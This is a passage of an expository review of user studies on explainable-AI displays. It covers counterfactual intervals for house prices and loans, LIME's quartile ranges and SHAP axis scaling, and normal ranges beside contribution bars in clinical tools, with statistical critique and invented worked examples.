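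Guessing would get about half of the forward questions right, but people may do better than that without any explanation. In Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics studied examples of a model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. On data about people's incomes, they were right about 71% of the time without explanations. Seeing LIME explanations of the examples added about 11 points, while none of the other four methods tested on that data produced a clear improvement. The task was different, so the 71% can't serve as a baseline for the 84% in the retail study. That study had no baseline of its own, so the ranges may have helped a lot or only a little.

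*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* shows that a plausible explanation can add little to accuracy. It compares accuracy with and without the explanation, using a language model in place of human readers. Naming the single most important word or phrase changed accuracy by about one percentage point or less in either direction, while step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24 points.

The forward questions also nearly gave away the answer. The method computed the ranges for the same case that participants had to judge, using that case's real sales. Someone who sees five values outside five "reasonable" ranges can guess that the prediction was unreasonable without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal avoid this by testing people on different cases from the ones explained. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) withholds the AI's answer during the test so that participants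 have to infer it from the explanation. The retail study's counterfactual question had a similar weakness, since the trends and ranges already showed which way to move the inputs. All participants in that study also saw the same three cases, which may have been easy.

A control group could have seen, for example, each feature's ordinary range in past data, which is less informative than MC-BRP but less confusing than no explanation. That would have shown whether people benefited from the model-based ranges or just from having something to compare the values with. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) used a similar design for another task, comparing groups given no explanation, an empty one or one they could act on. Their average errors per selection in the final test were 2.87, 3.05 and 2.52, respectively. Satisfaction with the practice round did not differ significantly between the groups.

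### Understanding the errors without trusting the model more

Both groups in the retail study rated four statements near the start and again at the end. At the end, people who had seen the ranges agreed significantly more with "I understand why the model makes large errors in predictions" (χ² = 18.2). The groups did not differ significantly in trust, in support for using the model, or in agreement that it produced mostly reasonable outputs. With groups of 44 and 31, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on any of these.

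The first result is a self-report, and the design may have exaggerated it. The treatment group had just received a simple account of why errors happen, while the control group had just considered whether they could explain an error from inputs and outcomes alone, which may have reminded them how little they knew. Lučić also recruited the control group after the treatment group, so assignment was not random, although the groups' first ratings did not differ significantly.

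Reported understanding increased among practitioners from the retailer (χ² = 6.94) and more strongly among university researchers (χ² = 14.2). Practitioners made up 52% of the treatment group and 58% of the control group. Among people who saw the ranges, practitioners and researchers did not differ significantly in how well they said they understood the errors, but they did differ on the other three statements. More researchers trusted the model and supported using it, while most practitioners were neutral about trusting it. Most practitioners and most researchers thought its outputs were mostly reasonable, but more practitioners than researchers disagreed.

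The practitioners may have been warier because they knew the stores and what a bad forecast costs. They may also have been warier before they saw any ranges, and comparing final ratings cannot rule that out. Lučić does not report simulation scores by background, so it is unknown whether the retailer's staff interpreted the ranges as well as the researchers did.

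## Ranges that show what would change a house-price prediction

The retail study can't show how much its ranges helped, because nobody answered the same questions without them. Röber and colleagues' study of house prices included a group that saw no explanation, and compared counterfactual intervals with SHAP scores and single-value counterfactuals. Only the people who saw intervals did significantly better than that group. They did not do significantly better than people who saw the other explanations, and they were no better at predicting the model's output.

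### From one altered house to an interval

A point counterfactual is one altered version of a case that gets a different prediction. The invented house has 120 square metres, is 45 years old and has a predicted price of 325,000 euros. Suppose each extra square metre adds 2,000 euros to the prediction for houses like this one, and each extra year of age subtracts 1,200. The smallest change that lowers the prediction by 50,000 euros, to 275,000, is to reduce the floor area to 95 square metres and keep the age the same. This change is the smallest only if the method has put both features on a common scale, because square metres and years can't be compared directly.

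Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, write the search for such a point as

minimise d(x, x̂) subject to h(x) ≥ τ

where x̂ is the real case, x is the altered one and d is the distance between them. The formula is for yes-or-no decisions, so h is the model's score and τ is the lowest score that counts as a yes. For the house, the condition becomes a predicted price of at most 275,000.

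The nearest case that meets the condition usually lies on the boundary, so a slightly different value can miss the target. At 96 square metres, for example, the predicted price is 277,000, which is too low. This hardly matters for a house, but Maragno and colleagues are concerned with people such as loan applicants. An applicant who is told that a salary of 50,000 dollars would have been enough may reapply with slightly less and be rejected again. Their method would instead give a range, such as 50,000 to 54,200 dollars, in which every salary leads to approval.

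### How the method finds a safe box

To get a range, the method requires the prediction to hold for a whole neighbourhood of altered cases:

minimise d(x, x̂) subject to h(x + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖∞ ≤ ρ

Here s is a small shift in the features, and the condition on s limits each feature's shift to the radius ρ. These shifts fill a box around x, and its sides are the intervals that the reader sees. The method searches for the nearest box in which every case gets the desired prediction. Readers can therefore combine any values from the intervals and still get that prediction, which the "reasonable ranges" for sales forecasts did not guarantee.

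With features scaled from 0 to 1 and a radius of 0.05, each interval covers one tenth of the feature's span. If the data span 200 square metres of floor area and 100 years of age, the intervals are 20 square metres and 10 years wide. A box centred on 95 square metres and 45 years would fail, because its largest and newest house, with 105 square metres and an age of 40, has a predicted price of 301,000. Moving the centre down to 82 square metres solves the problem, because the box then runs from 72 to 92 square metres and from 40 to 50 years, and the highest predicted price in it is exactly 275,000.

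The software finds the box by alternating between two searches. The first finds the nearest centre that works for every shift on a list, which at first contains only "no shift". The second checks the box around that centre for the shift that violates the condition most. The software adds that shift to the list and repeats both searches until it finds no violations, which takes two rounds in the example. Maragno and colleagues prove that the procedure finishes for decision trees, collections of trees and common neural networks. A tree's predictions jump from one value to another, which can keep the search going forever, so for trees they substitute a continuous function that gives the same decisions except on the boundaries.

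Both ends of the resulting interval are easy to misread. The lower end, 72 square metres, reflects only the radius the designer chose, and a house of 60 square metres would have an even lower predicted price. Similarly, a salary range of 50,000 to 54,200 dollars suggests that 60,000 would be too much, but the method doesn't show whether it would be. The upper end, 92 square metres, is safe but not exact, because a 45-year-old house with 95 square metres also meets the target. For this house, the point counterfactual marks the boundary more precisely than the interval.

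A larger radius gives readers a wider range of values, but it also moves the box further from the real house. The centre of the box differs from the real house by 38 square metres, compared with 25 for the point counterfactual. The designer sets the width of the interval in advance, so it does not reflect uncertainty about the price.

The guarantee covers only the model the method examined. If the model's owner retrains it and the new version prices every house 5,000 euros higher, some houses in the box will miss the target. Maragno and colleagues treat robustness to retraining as a separate problem, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a growing body of work on it.

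### Four groups and three blocks of tasks

Röber and colleagues recruited 236 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Almost all had a university degree, and the study required no knowledge of AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or counterfactual intervals, with an average of 59 people per group.

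The model predicted the prices of Dutch houses from ten features, including living area, garden size and year of construction. The houses were synthetic but resembled real ones. On houses outside its training data, the model accounted for 77% of the variation in price. The researchers did little to tune it, so that people would have some reason not to rely on it every time.

Both kinds of counterfactual showed changes that would lower the price by 50,000 without changing the postcode, energy rating or monument status. The intervals came from Maragno and colleagues' method with a radius of 0.05, which makes each interval one tenth as wide as the feature's span. That width suits living area better than bathrooms. The houses had one to three bathrooms, so a tenth of that span is a fifth of a bathroom. An interval that narrow contains at most one whole number and gives the reader no more choice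 than a single value.

| Block | What people saw | Task | Interval group compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20 houses | Features, prediction and explanation | Estimate the true price | Significantly smaller errors |
| 2: 20 houses | Features only | Estimate the true price and the model's prediction | No significant difference on either |
| 3: 15 houses | Features only | Let the AI estimate the price, or do it oneself | Chose the AI significantly more often |
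| 3: 15 houses | Seven of the ten features | The same choice | No significant difference |

In the first block, people learned the true price after each estimate. In the second, they learned the true price and the prediction, and everyone outside the control group also saw the explanation. The third block gave no feedback or explanations, so any effect on reliance had to carry over from the first 40 houses. Each error in that block lowered a score that determined the person's chance of winning a £50 gift card.

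### Whether intervals beat the other explanations

According to the paper's abstract, the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", but according to its discussion, there were no statistically significant differences between the explanation types. Both statements are based on the same comparisons with the control group. In the first block, errors were 0.164 standard deviations smaller than the control group's with intervals, 0.123 smaller with point counterfactuals and 0.097 smaller with SHAP scores, after a transformation that made the errors more evenly distributed. Only the reduction with intervals was significant, though the p-value for point counterfactuals was 0.079, not far from the usual cut-off of 0.05.

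Intervals beat points by only 0.041 standard deviations. The published coefficients and p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each comparison with the control group. If the groups were of similar size, the standard error for comparing intervals with points is about the same, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 in favour of points to 0.18 in favour of intervals. The study therefore doesn't show whether an interval is better than a single value. Even the advantage of intervals over no explanation is modest. Its implied p-value is about 0.02, which would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for comparing three groups with the control.

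An ambiguity in the paper also affects the first block. The methods section describes the counterfactuals' target first as 50,000 below the true price and then as 50,000 below the predicted price. The predicted price is the natural choice for explaining a prediction. If the researchers used the true price, both kinds of counterfactual contained a clue to the price that people had to estimate, and the SHAP scores did not.

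Point counterfactuals did better in a study of 127 volunteers by Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), where they helped people predict a simple AI system's decisions more accurately than they did with no explanation. People also found explanations easier to understand when they mentioned categories rather than continuous quantities. House prices depend mostly on quantities, which may partly explain why point counterfactuals did less well for house prices. The reliance on quantities would also favour intervals, since only quantities can have them, but nobody has tested this explanation.

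### Understanding or following

In the first block, people could reduce their errors just by copying the AI's prediction. Röber and colleagues found that people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI.

The two significant results for intervals could therefore have a single cause. If intervals made people more willing to follow the AI, people who saw them would estimate prices more accurately in the first block and choose the AI more often in the third. The differences between men and women fit the same pattern. Women made smaller errors and relied on the AI more, and none of the background traits the researchers measured fully explained this. Röber and colleagues suggest that women understood the model better and therefore trusted it more, but women may instead have made smaller errors because they followed the AI more.

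Measuring how far people's estimates were from the prediction, as well as from the true price, would help to show whether the interval group understood the model or merely followed it. People who understood it should stay close to good predictions and move away from bad ones, while people who followed it would stay close to both.

The second block tested understanding more directly, and no group did significantly better than the others. In the income study, people who saw SHAP charts did get better at predicting the model's output. That task was easier because the output was a yes or no, and the SHAP group had passed a test on reading the charts. In the house-price study, people had to name an amount, and each counterfactual explained only what would make one house 50,000 cheaper. Knowing that 72 to 92 square metres would lower one house's price by that much helps little in pricing the next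 house from ten features. With about 59 people per group, a small benefit remains possible.

The intervals increased participants' reliance on the AI, which was probably good for them because the AI was usually better at pricing houses than they were. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, which they name as a limitation. An explanation that led people to follow every prediction would therefore have looked as successful as one that helped them recognise the good ones, so the study does not show that the extra reliance was warranted.

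The effect on reliance also disappeared when three features were hidden. In those trials, people in all four groups chose the AI more than half the time. The missing information may have given people such a strong reason to let the AI decide that the earlier explanations made little difference.

### How large the effect on reliance was

The logistic regression coefficient for reliance is 3.989, which means that showing intervals multiplies the odds of choosing the AI by e^3.989, or about 54. Someone who would choose the AI for half of the houses without explanations (odds of 1 to 1) would choose it for about 98% of them with intervals (odds of 54 to 1).

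The interval group as a whole may not have chosen the AI that often, because the regression gives each participant a personal starting point and the coefficient compares people with the same starting point. Some people may choose the AI almost always or almost never, and multiplying their odds by 54 changes their behaviour much less. Someone who would choose the AI once in a thousand times would now choose it about once in twenty, and someone who already chose it 99% of the time could hardly choose it more often.

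A common approximation shows how much this can matter:

average effect ≈ β / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the personal starting points. With an invented σ of 5, the coefficient shrinks from 3.989 to about 1.28. If the control group chose the AI for half of the houses on average, the interval group would then choose it for about 78%. That is still a large difference, but far from 98%.

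The estimate is also imprecise. Röber and colleagues report p < 0.01 for it. If the p-value was just below 0.01, the 95% confidence interval runs from odds about 2.6 times higher to more than 1,000 times higher.

The proportions are therefore a better measure of the size of the effect. The paper plots them for each group but does not state them in its text. They are estimates from a statistical model for women of average age with a bachelor's degree. Since 62% of the participants were men, who relied on the AI less, they probably overstate how often the sample as a whole chose the AI.

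### Sentences, tables and pictures

Participants saw their explanations as sentences, a table or a picture, again assigned at random. Only the picture required chart-reading, but Röber and colleagues used the format just as a control variable. When they controlled for format and participants' experience, the interval effect in the first block was almost unchanged, at 0.159 standard deviations.

The paper does not report results for each format. Its supplement contains the regression coefficients, but a coefficient for format would only show whether pictures did better or worse on average across all the explanations. Testing whether drawn intervals helped more than written ones would require a term for each combination of explanation and format, and the paper describes no such analysis. Each combination also had only about 20 people, enough to detect only a large difference. The study is therefore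 much weaker evidence about the effect of drawing a range than about the effect of giving a range at all. *Processed data counterfactual online study* (2025), a dataset from the University of Amsterdam, appears to contain the responses and might allow a rough comparison.

An earlier study, *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), did compare formats directly. It showed 252 adults in the United States explanations of rejected loan applications. Half saw point counterfactuals and half saw intervals for the same applications. The method that computed the intervals also guarantees approval for every combination of values within them. Each person saw the explanations as a table, as sentences or as number lines, on which a dot marked a point and a shaded bar marked an interval. For one application, the point counterfactual gave an applicant income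 of $854 a month, and the interval ran from $412 to $1,013.

Participants answered 12 questions that had correct answers. In four, they chose the change most likely to get an application approved. In another four, they predicted whether a new application would succeed. In the last four, they picked the feature of an approved application where a small change would be most likely to get it rejected. People who saw intervals averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those who saw points. The point group did only slightly better than guessing, which would produce about 4.3 correct answers if a prediction counted as correct whenever it was on the right side of the four-point scale.

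The gap is far larger than any in the house-price study, partly because of how the researchers wrote the questions. For the last four, they took an application that fitted the explanation and moved one feature, which was the correct answer, close to the end of its approved range. People with intervals could see where the ranges ended, while people with points had no way of knowing. The result shows that lay readers can check values against a range, which is useful for a loan applicant. It is weaker evidence that they understood the model better beyond what the range showed.

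People's descriptions of their reasoning support this interpretation. Of the 125 people given points, 45 judged applications by whether the numbers were close to the suggested ones, without knowing how close was close enough. Only 14 of the 127 people given intervals did this, while 59 said they checked whether values were inside the intervals. Some assumed that an application with most values inside the intervals was fairly likely to succeed, but the guarantee applies only when all of them are inside.

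The format made no detectable difference to the number of correct answers. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 22 times more likely if format had no effect than if it had one. People answered faster with number lines, taking an average of 6.0 minutes for the 12 questions compared with 8.2 for sentences. With tables and sentences, people who saw intervals were more confident in their answers than people who saw points, but with number lines the two groups were about equally confident. So drawing the ranges on number lines did not confuse people, at least after a short training exercise and with only four features on the screen. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much any of the formats helped.

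Many participants could read the explanations but did not see why the model had such rules. In written comments, 69 of the 252 questioned the suggested values, for example when they were told to earn less or borrow more. An income range of 412 to 1,013 dollars is open to the same objection, because it looks as if the bank would reject someone for earning 1,200. The model might do so, but the range guarantees nothing about values outside it. The training had told participants to set aside their expectations about such changes, but a real applicant gets no such instruction. A few participants already suspected the lender of being predatory.

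## Value ranges and axis scales that confused LIME and SHAP users

The people who read loan ranges well had first completed a short training exercise. LIME also shows ranges, as conditions such as "0.3 < F2 ≤ 0.5" beside a bar, but its standard display doesn't explain them. Although they look much like the intervals in the loan study, with LIME's default settings they only show which quarter of the data the feature's value belongs to. Even people with technical training found this confusing.

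### How LIME turns a number into a condition

LIME first divides each numerical feature into bins. According to its documentation, the default is quartiles, so each of the four bins contains a quarter of the values in the dataset. LIME finds the bin that contains the house's value and prints that bin's limits as the condition. The lowest and highest bins have only one printed limit, as in "F1 < 0.26".

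LIME then computes a weight for the condition and shows it as a bar. It generates 5,000 altered houses by default, choosing a random bin for each feature and then a random value inside that bin. LIME's linear formula uses a 1 for each feature that is in the same bin as in the real house and a 0 for each other feature, instead of the values themselves. Altered houses with more 1s count for more. The weight therefore compares houses inside the bin with houses outside it, and the exact floor area matters only because it determines the bin.

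Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the values that these weights approach as LIME tries more altered cases. If a model adds a fixed amount λ for each unit of a feature, the result is

weight = λ × (average value in this case's bin − mean of the other bins' averages)

Suppose floor areas are spread evenly between 50 and 150 square metres, and a model adds 2,000 euros for each square metre. The quartile limits are 75, 100 and 125. A house of 99 square metres is in the bin from 75 to 100, where the average is 87.5. The other three bins average 104.2, so LIME's weight is about −33,000 euros. An otherwise identical house of 101 square metres is in the next bin, where the weight is about +33,000 euros. The model's prices for the two houses differ by only 4,000 euros, but LIME shows a different range for each and draws the bars in opposite directions.

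Houses of 76 and 99 square metres get the same range and weight, even though the model's predicted prices for them differ by 46,000 euros.

The number of bins also affects the result:

| Method | Range and weight for 99 m² | Range and weight for 101 m² |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 4 bins (default) | 75 to 100: −33,000 | 100 to 125: +33,000 |
| LIME, 5 bins | 90 to 110: 0 | 90 to 110: 0 |
| LIME, 10 bins | 90 to 100: −11,000 | 100 to 110: +11,000 |
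| SHAP | no range: −2,000 | no range: +2,000 |

With five bins, both houses fall in the middle bin, whose average floor area equals the mean of the other bins' averages. LIME then gives floor area a weight of zero, however much it affects the price. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model. SHAP does not use bins, and for a linear model it calculates a feature's contribution by multiplying the feature's coefficient by the difference between its value and its average.

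LIME is supposed to describe the model near one case. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that binning the data first makes the altered cases LIME generates resemble the whole dataset more than the surroundings of that case. LIME gives more weight to similar cases to compensate, but it measures similarity by counting shared bins. When explaining a prediction for a house of 99 square metres, it therefore treats a house of 76 square metres as more similar than one of 101.

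### Testing LIME and SHAP on trained users

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested LIME and SHAP on 46 people with experience in machine learning and data science. These participants do not count as non-experts, although 34 were new to explanation methods. The researchers randomly assigned 24 to LIME and 22 to SHAP, and briefly trained them to read the displays.

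The model used five features to sort Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a pilot, people had relied on their own ideas about features such as crime instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. They also rescaled the values. A participant who saw "0.26 < F1 < 0.36" could not use knowledge of housing to interpret it.

In the comprehension test, participants studied three low-price homes with explanations, then answered questions about two others. One was far from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one price class to another, and the other was close to it. A correct answer scored 2 points, a wrong one −1 and "I do not know" 0. In the next test, participants predicted which class the model would give two more homes, both of which it had misclassified. They repeated these predictions after seeing counterfactual and misclassified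 examples with explanations.

| Measure | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension score, far from the boundary | 5.42 | 8.18 |
| Comprehension score, near the boundary | 6.00 | 5.55 |
| Score for predicting the model | 6.38 | 5.64 |
| Correct predictions of the model's class | 20 of 48 (42%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| Correct predictions after the extra examples | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

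SHAP users did significantly better than LIME users on the home far from the boundary, but SHAP users' scores fell significantly on the home near it. Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP is harder to understand near a boundary. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because there was only one home of each kind and the one near the boundary may have been harder for some other reason. Across both homes, scores did not differ significantly between the two tools.

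Participants also misjudged how well they were doing. The researchers asked 20 of them, and 15 said the first home had been harder. One explained that by the second home it was clear how to use the charts. None of the 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

At first, neither group predicted the model's class much better than random guessing among the three classes, which would be right a third of the time. The extra examples seemed to help both groups, and LIME users then scored significantly higher on prediction than SHAP users. But everyone was answering the same questions about the same homes for a second time, and no group did so without the new examples, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

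### Ranges that changed from case to case

In one example from the study, the model put two homes in the low-price class. LIME's condition was "0.26 < F1 < 0.36" for one and "F1 < 0.26" for the other. Participants could not see why homes in the same class had different ranges. One LIME user was also puzzled when homes in different classes had the same range for a feature.

The researchers told participants that the ranges depended on interactions between features, and they recommend showing how feature values are correlated. But LIME doesn't work that way by default. It sets each feature's ranges using the quartiles of that feature's values, without using the model, the predicted class or the other features. Interactions can change the weight LIME gives a range but not the range's limits. The two ranges in the example meet at 0.26, as the lowest two quartile bins would. The homes had different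 ranges simply because the first had a higher F1. Homes in different classes can share a range if their values are in the same quarter of the data.

Participants who accepted the researchers' explanation were therefore still misinformed. A better explanation would have been "this home's F1 is in the lowest quarter of the data".

Jalali and colleagues blame the ranges for most users' confusion, but they don't say how many people the ranges confused, and they describe only one LIME user as completely confused by the display. The ranges may also have helped. Asked what the model would predict from F1 alone, LIME users were right more often than SHAP users, who struggled to find a threshold. LIME's range gave its users limits to compare the new value with. But those limits are quartiles, and the model may behave the same on both sides of a quartile, so comparing values with them could easily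 fail on other homes.

LIME's conditions may also seem easier to understand than they are. Among LIME users, those with average confidence had a median comprehension score of 14.0, while the most confident had 10.0. Less experienced users scored higher than more experienced ones, and people who took longer did better. Among SHAP users, the more confident and the more experienced scored higher. These groups were small. *LIMEtree* (2020) found a similar mismatch for explanations of images in a pilot with eight people. Everyone called LIME easy or very easy to use, but they answered more questions correctly with another method.

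### Small contributions drawn as long bars

The SHAP users had a different problem, which didn't involve feature-level ranges. Each chart's axis was scaled to fit its own contributions. Suppose the largest contribution to one home's class probability is 0.40 and the largest for another is 0.04. If both charts draw their longest bar 10 centimetres long, the two bars look equally important, and only the numbers on the axis show that one contribution is ten times the other.

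Eight SHAP users said the charts confused them and the changing scale led them to misread the values. They had to spend extra time working out the real contributions. All eight still improved on the second attempt at predicting the model, so the scaling did not stop them from learning.

Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales. These make bars comparable between cases, but on an axis that reaches 0.40, the bar for a contribution of 0.04 is only a centimetre long and harder to compare with its neighbours. A designer could keep a separate scale for each case if readers will only see one. Designers would face the same choice with contribution ranges, because an axis scaled to fit each case can make a narrow range look as wide as a broad one.

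### Process experts who learned to read the axes

People can recover from misreading an axis. In *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight experts in managing business processes as they used three kinds of plot. Only four of them also had expertise in machine learning. The plots were set in invented scenarios about patients recovering from fractures and customers closing bank accounts.

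The first plot showed SHAP bars for one case, with the features in no particular order. Two of the domain experts thought the top features were the most important, and one of the machine-learning experts thought the list was chronological. The domain experts' guess was reasonable, since LIME, for example, sorts its features by weight. Another plot had two vertical scales, one for the average outcome and one for the number of past cases, and two domain experts found it confusing. The experts worked out how to read both plots correctly without explicit help.

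The experts did need help with some other problems. One domain expert could not tell what "correlation" meant on the axis of the SHAP plot, and several experts needed an explanation of what made a feature "stable" over time. The domain experts were much faster in their second scenario, regardless of which scenario came second, which suggests that practice helped.

Users who read a plot correctly did not always reason soundly from it. Four experts made the right decision in one task by looking only at the latest point in a plot of changing contributions, which happened to work. One domain expert saw that having no rehabilitation had a value of −0.15 and wondered if prescribing rehabilitation would change that to +0.85. SHAP gives no basis for that calculation. The machine-learning experts were more cautious, often objecting that the plots showed correlation, not causation. They also suggested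 adding more ranges, in the form of box plots, to show the uncertainty in average outcomes.

The study had eight participants and no scored test, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. Participants could also think aloud and question an interviewer for more than an hour, which users of a finished product usually can't do.

### Faults of the display and faults of ranges

Software could fix several of these problems without removing any ranges, by giving every chart the same axis, sorting the features and printing "second-lowest quarter of homes" beside LIME's condition. In *Why model why?* (2020), six people new to explanation methods rated how well they could interpret LIME's output at 3.66 out of 10 on average. After a short explanation of each part, they rated a second output at 7.66. These are only their own ratings, but their descriptions of the charts also improved. Five of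 them wanted a legend, titles or a short explanation added to the display.

Even with a label, the 99-square-metre house would still get a weight of −33,000 and the 101-square-metre house +33,000, because LIME's binning causes the jump. Using more bins makes the jump smaller. Developers can also turn binning off, which removes the ranges.

Readers tend to assume that something changes at the ends of a range, as they could with the "reasonable ranges" for sales forecasts. This difficulty would remain even with good labels and a better method. We can't tell from Jalali and colleagues' study how much harm it does, because the study had no version of LIME without ranges, and LIME and SHAP differ in many other ways.

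LIME has not been updated to fix the problem. Jalali and colleagues tested version 0.2.0.1, released in June 2020, and piwheels still listed it as the latest release in June 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated their comparison with labelled bins or fixed axes.

Unclear labels can also confuse users about other kinds of range. *FINCH* (2025), a tool that shows how features jointly affect one prediction, includes a display of uncertainty. All of its test users were experienced in machine learning, but some were initially unsure what "uncertainty" referred to, and one thought it meant uncertainty in the model's prediction.

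## Normal ranges beside patient values in clinical tools

Clinicians should find normal ranges easier to read than LIME's unlabelled quartiles because they see normal ranges on almost every laboratory report. But a normal range describes values in healthy people and has nothing to do with the model. A clinician who sees one beside a contribution bar may judge the patient better and still misunderstand why the model made its prediction.

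### What counts as normal

Laboratories call the normal range a reference interval. *Establishing reference intervals for common hematology test parameters from apparently healthy geriatrics* explains that it usually covers the middle 95% of apparently healthy people, leaving out 2.5% at each end. One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside it on any given test. With seven independent tests, the chance that a healthy person has at least one result out of range is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

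*Reference range*, a paper on the statistics of these intervals, discourages the term "normal range" because it suggests that a result must be either normal or abnormal. *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records* points out that the value at which a physician's decision changes depends on the available treatments and the physician's experience, not on the percentiles of healthy people used to set the limits. For patients with a long-term illness, doctors may use a target range instead.

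A population's range can also be too wide for one person. An individual's results often vary less than the population's, according to *Comparative evaluation of methods to determine intra‐individual reference ranges*, so an important change can stay within the normal range.

A contribution bar labelled "potassium 5.3" doesn't show whether 5.3 is high. Adding the normal range, "3.5 to 5.0", lets readers see that it is, even if they don't remember the limits.

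### A patient whose bars and ranges disagree

Suppose a heart-failure clinic uses a model to predict each patient's risk of hospital admission in the next month. The average prediction is 20%. The model adds 0.4 percentage points for each extra heartbeat per minute and 0.2 points for each extra unit of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. It subtracts 0.3 points for each extra unit of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and gives potassium no weight. For one patient, it predicts a risk of 27%.

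| Measurement | Patient | Normal range | Clinic average | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (per minute) | 95 | 60 to 100 | 70 | +10 |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 130 | 60 to 110 | 130 | 0 |
| Haemoglobin (g/L) | 125 | 130 to 170 | 115 | −3 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 5.3 | 3.5 to 5.0 | 4.5 | 0 |

Three of the four values are outside their normal ranges, but none of them raised the prediction. The whole increase came from the heart rate, which is normal.

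The two displays disagree because the normal range compares the patient with healthy people, while SHAP compares him with the average patient in the clinic. His creatinine is high but no higher than the clinic's average, so its contribution is zero. His haemoglobin is low for a healthy man but higher than in most of the clinic's patients, so it lowers the predicted risk. His heart rate is normal for a healthy person but well above what is usual in this clinic.

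A designer could reduce the disagreement by using healthy people as SHAP's baseline. If healthy people average 70 for heart rate, 85 for creatinine and 150 for haemoglobin, the model predicts a risk of 0.5% for them. The patient's contributions become +10, +9 and +7.5 percentage points, which, added to the 0.5% baseline, again give 27%. Haemoglobin now raises the risk instead of lowering it, although the patient and the model are the same. These bars fit the normal ranges better, but they no longer show why this patient's risk is higher than that of other patients in the clinic.

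Potassium contributes nothing to the prediction with either baseline, because the model doesn't use it. A clinician may still need to treat the high level. Showing the normal range helps the reader notice this problem, but it could mislead a reader who assumes that an abnormal value must have influenced the prediction.

Abnormal values can also count against a patient but be outweighed by other features. *Using the National Trauma Data Bank (NTDB) and machine learning* describes an injured patient with mildly raised heart and breathing rates. The model correctly predicted that he would survive, because his youth and consciousness mattered more. Someone who looked only at the abnormal vital signs might have expected it to predict death.

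### Why heart specialists asked for normal ranges

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Eight of the 15 had never used AI at work. The model predicted risk from seven blood measurements, and each participant saw three explanations of one prediction for the same patient: SHAP bars, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule.

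Twelve of the 15 participants ranked the SHAP bars first. Participants liked the quick overview the bars and colours gave, and ten said the explanation agreed with their clinical judgment. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to matter most, and it did. That agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of understanding, because a cardiologist could have named NT-proBNP without looking at the chart.

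The axis labels and units confused several participants at first. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion, but they didn't ask participants to read a second chart without help. Six people also misread the counterfactual table, mistaking its alternative versions of the patient for measurements over time.

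Participants suggested adding lines for normal or threshold values to the SHAP chart. "It would be complete for me if normal ranges were included," said one nurse. They routinely interpreted the same seven blood tests, so they presumably knew most of the ranges already. One cardiologist, for example, noticed that a counterfactual included a sodium level of 155 and called it incompatible with life. For them, a printed range would mainly save effort. It might be more useful to a general practitioner or a nurse from another ward.

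A normal range might add very little for NT-proBNP. The level is often high even in stable patients with chronic heart failure, so the display would mark many patients as abnormal without showing who was getting worse. Another cardiologist asked to see how values had changed, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* presents a clinical display that plots laboratory results and vital signs over time. The display also lists each feature's value and contribution and, for some features, the direction of the trend.

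The interviews are good evidence of what these professionals wanted, but weak evidence of how well a chart with normal ranges would work, because none of them saw one. One of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, so participants may have been more polite about it.

### Explaining the patient instead of the model

A dashboard from 2023 did put recommended ranges next to patients' values. Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, began by showing a SHAP display to four healthcare workers in Slovenia, who found it too complex. The researchers then designed five simpler panels:

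- The patient's details and predicted risk, with coloured marks showing whether values were in the recommended range.
- A patient summary, which placed each value on a chart of all patients' values and showed the recommended range.
- Risk factors with SHAP percentages, and a note comparing each value with its recommended range.
- Recommended changes, based on counterfactuals.
- The patient's predicted risk over time.

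The summary therefore gave two ranges for the same measurement. The chart's spread showed what was common among patients, and the recommended range showed what was healthy.

Eleven people with backgrounds in nursing and patient care tried an early version in interviews. When asked why the system predicted a high risk, all 11 pointed to values above the recommended ranges, and the researchers marked every answer correct. One participant cited a blood sugar of 7.5 and called it the biggest indicator of diabetes. That answer is a good explanation of why a person might develop diabetes, but it explains the prediction only if the model also relied on blood sugar, and the recommended range does not show whether it did.

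The risk-factor panel encouraged this substitution. Its notes used the recommended range to explain why a factor raised or lowered the risk, although SHAP had calculated the contribution without that range. For the invented heart patient, such a note would have to explain a contribution of −3 by saying that his haemoglobin was too low. The dashboard also used red for both unhealthy values and factors that raised the predicted risk, which made the two easy to confuse.

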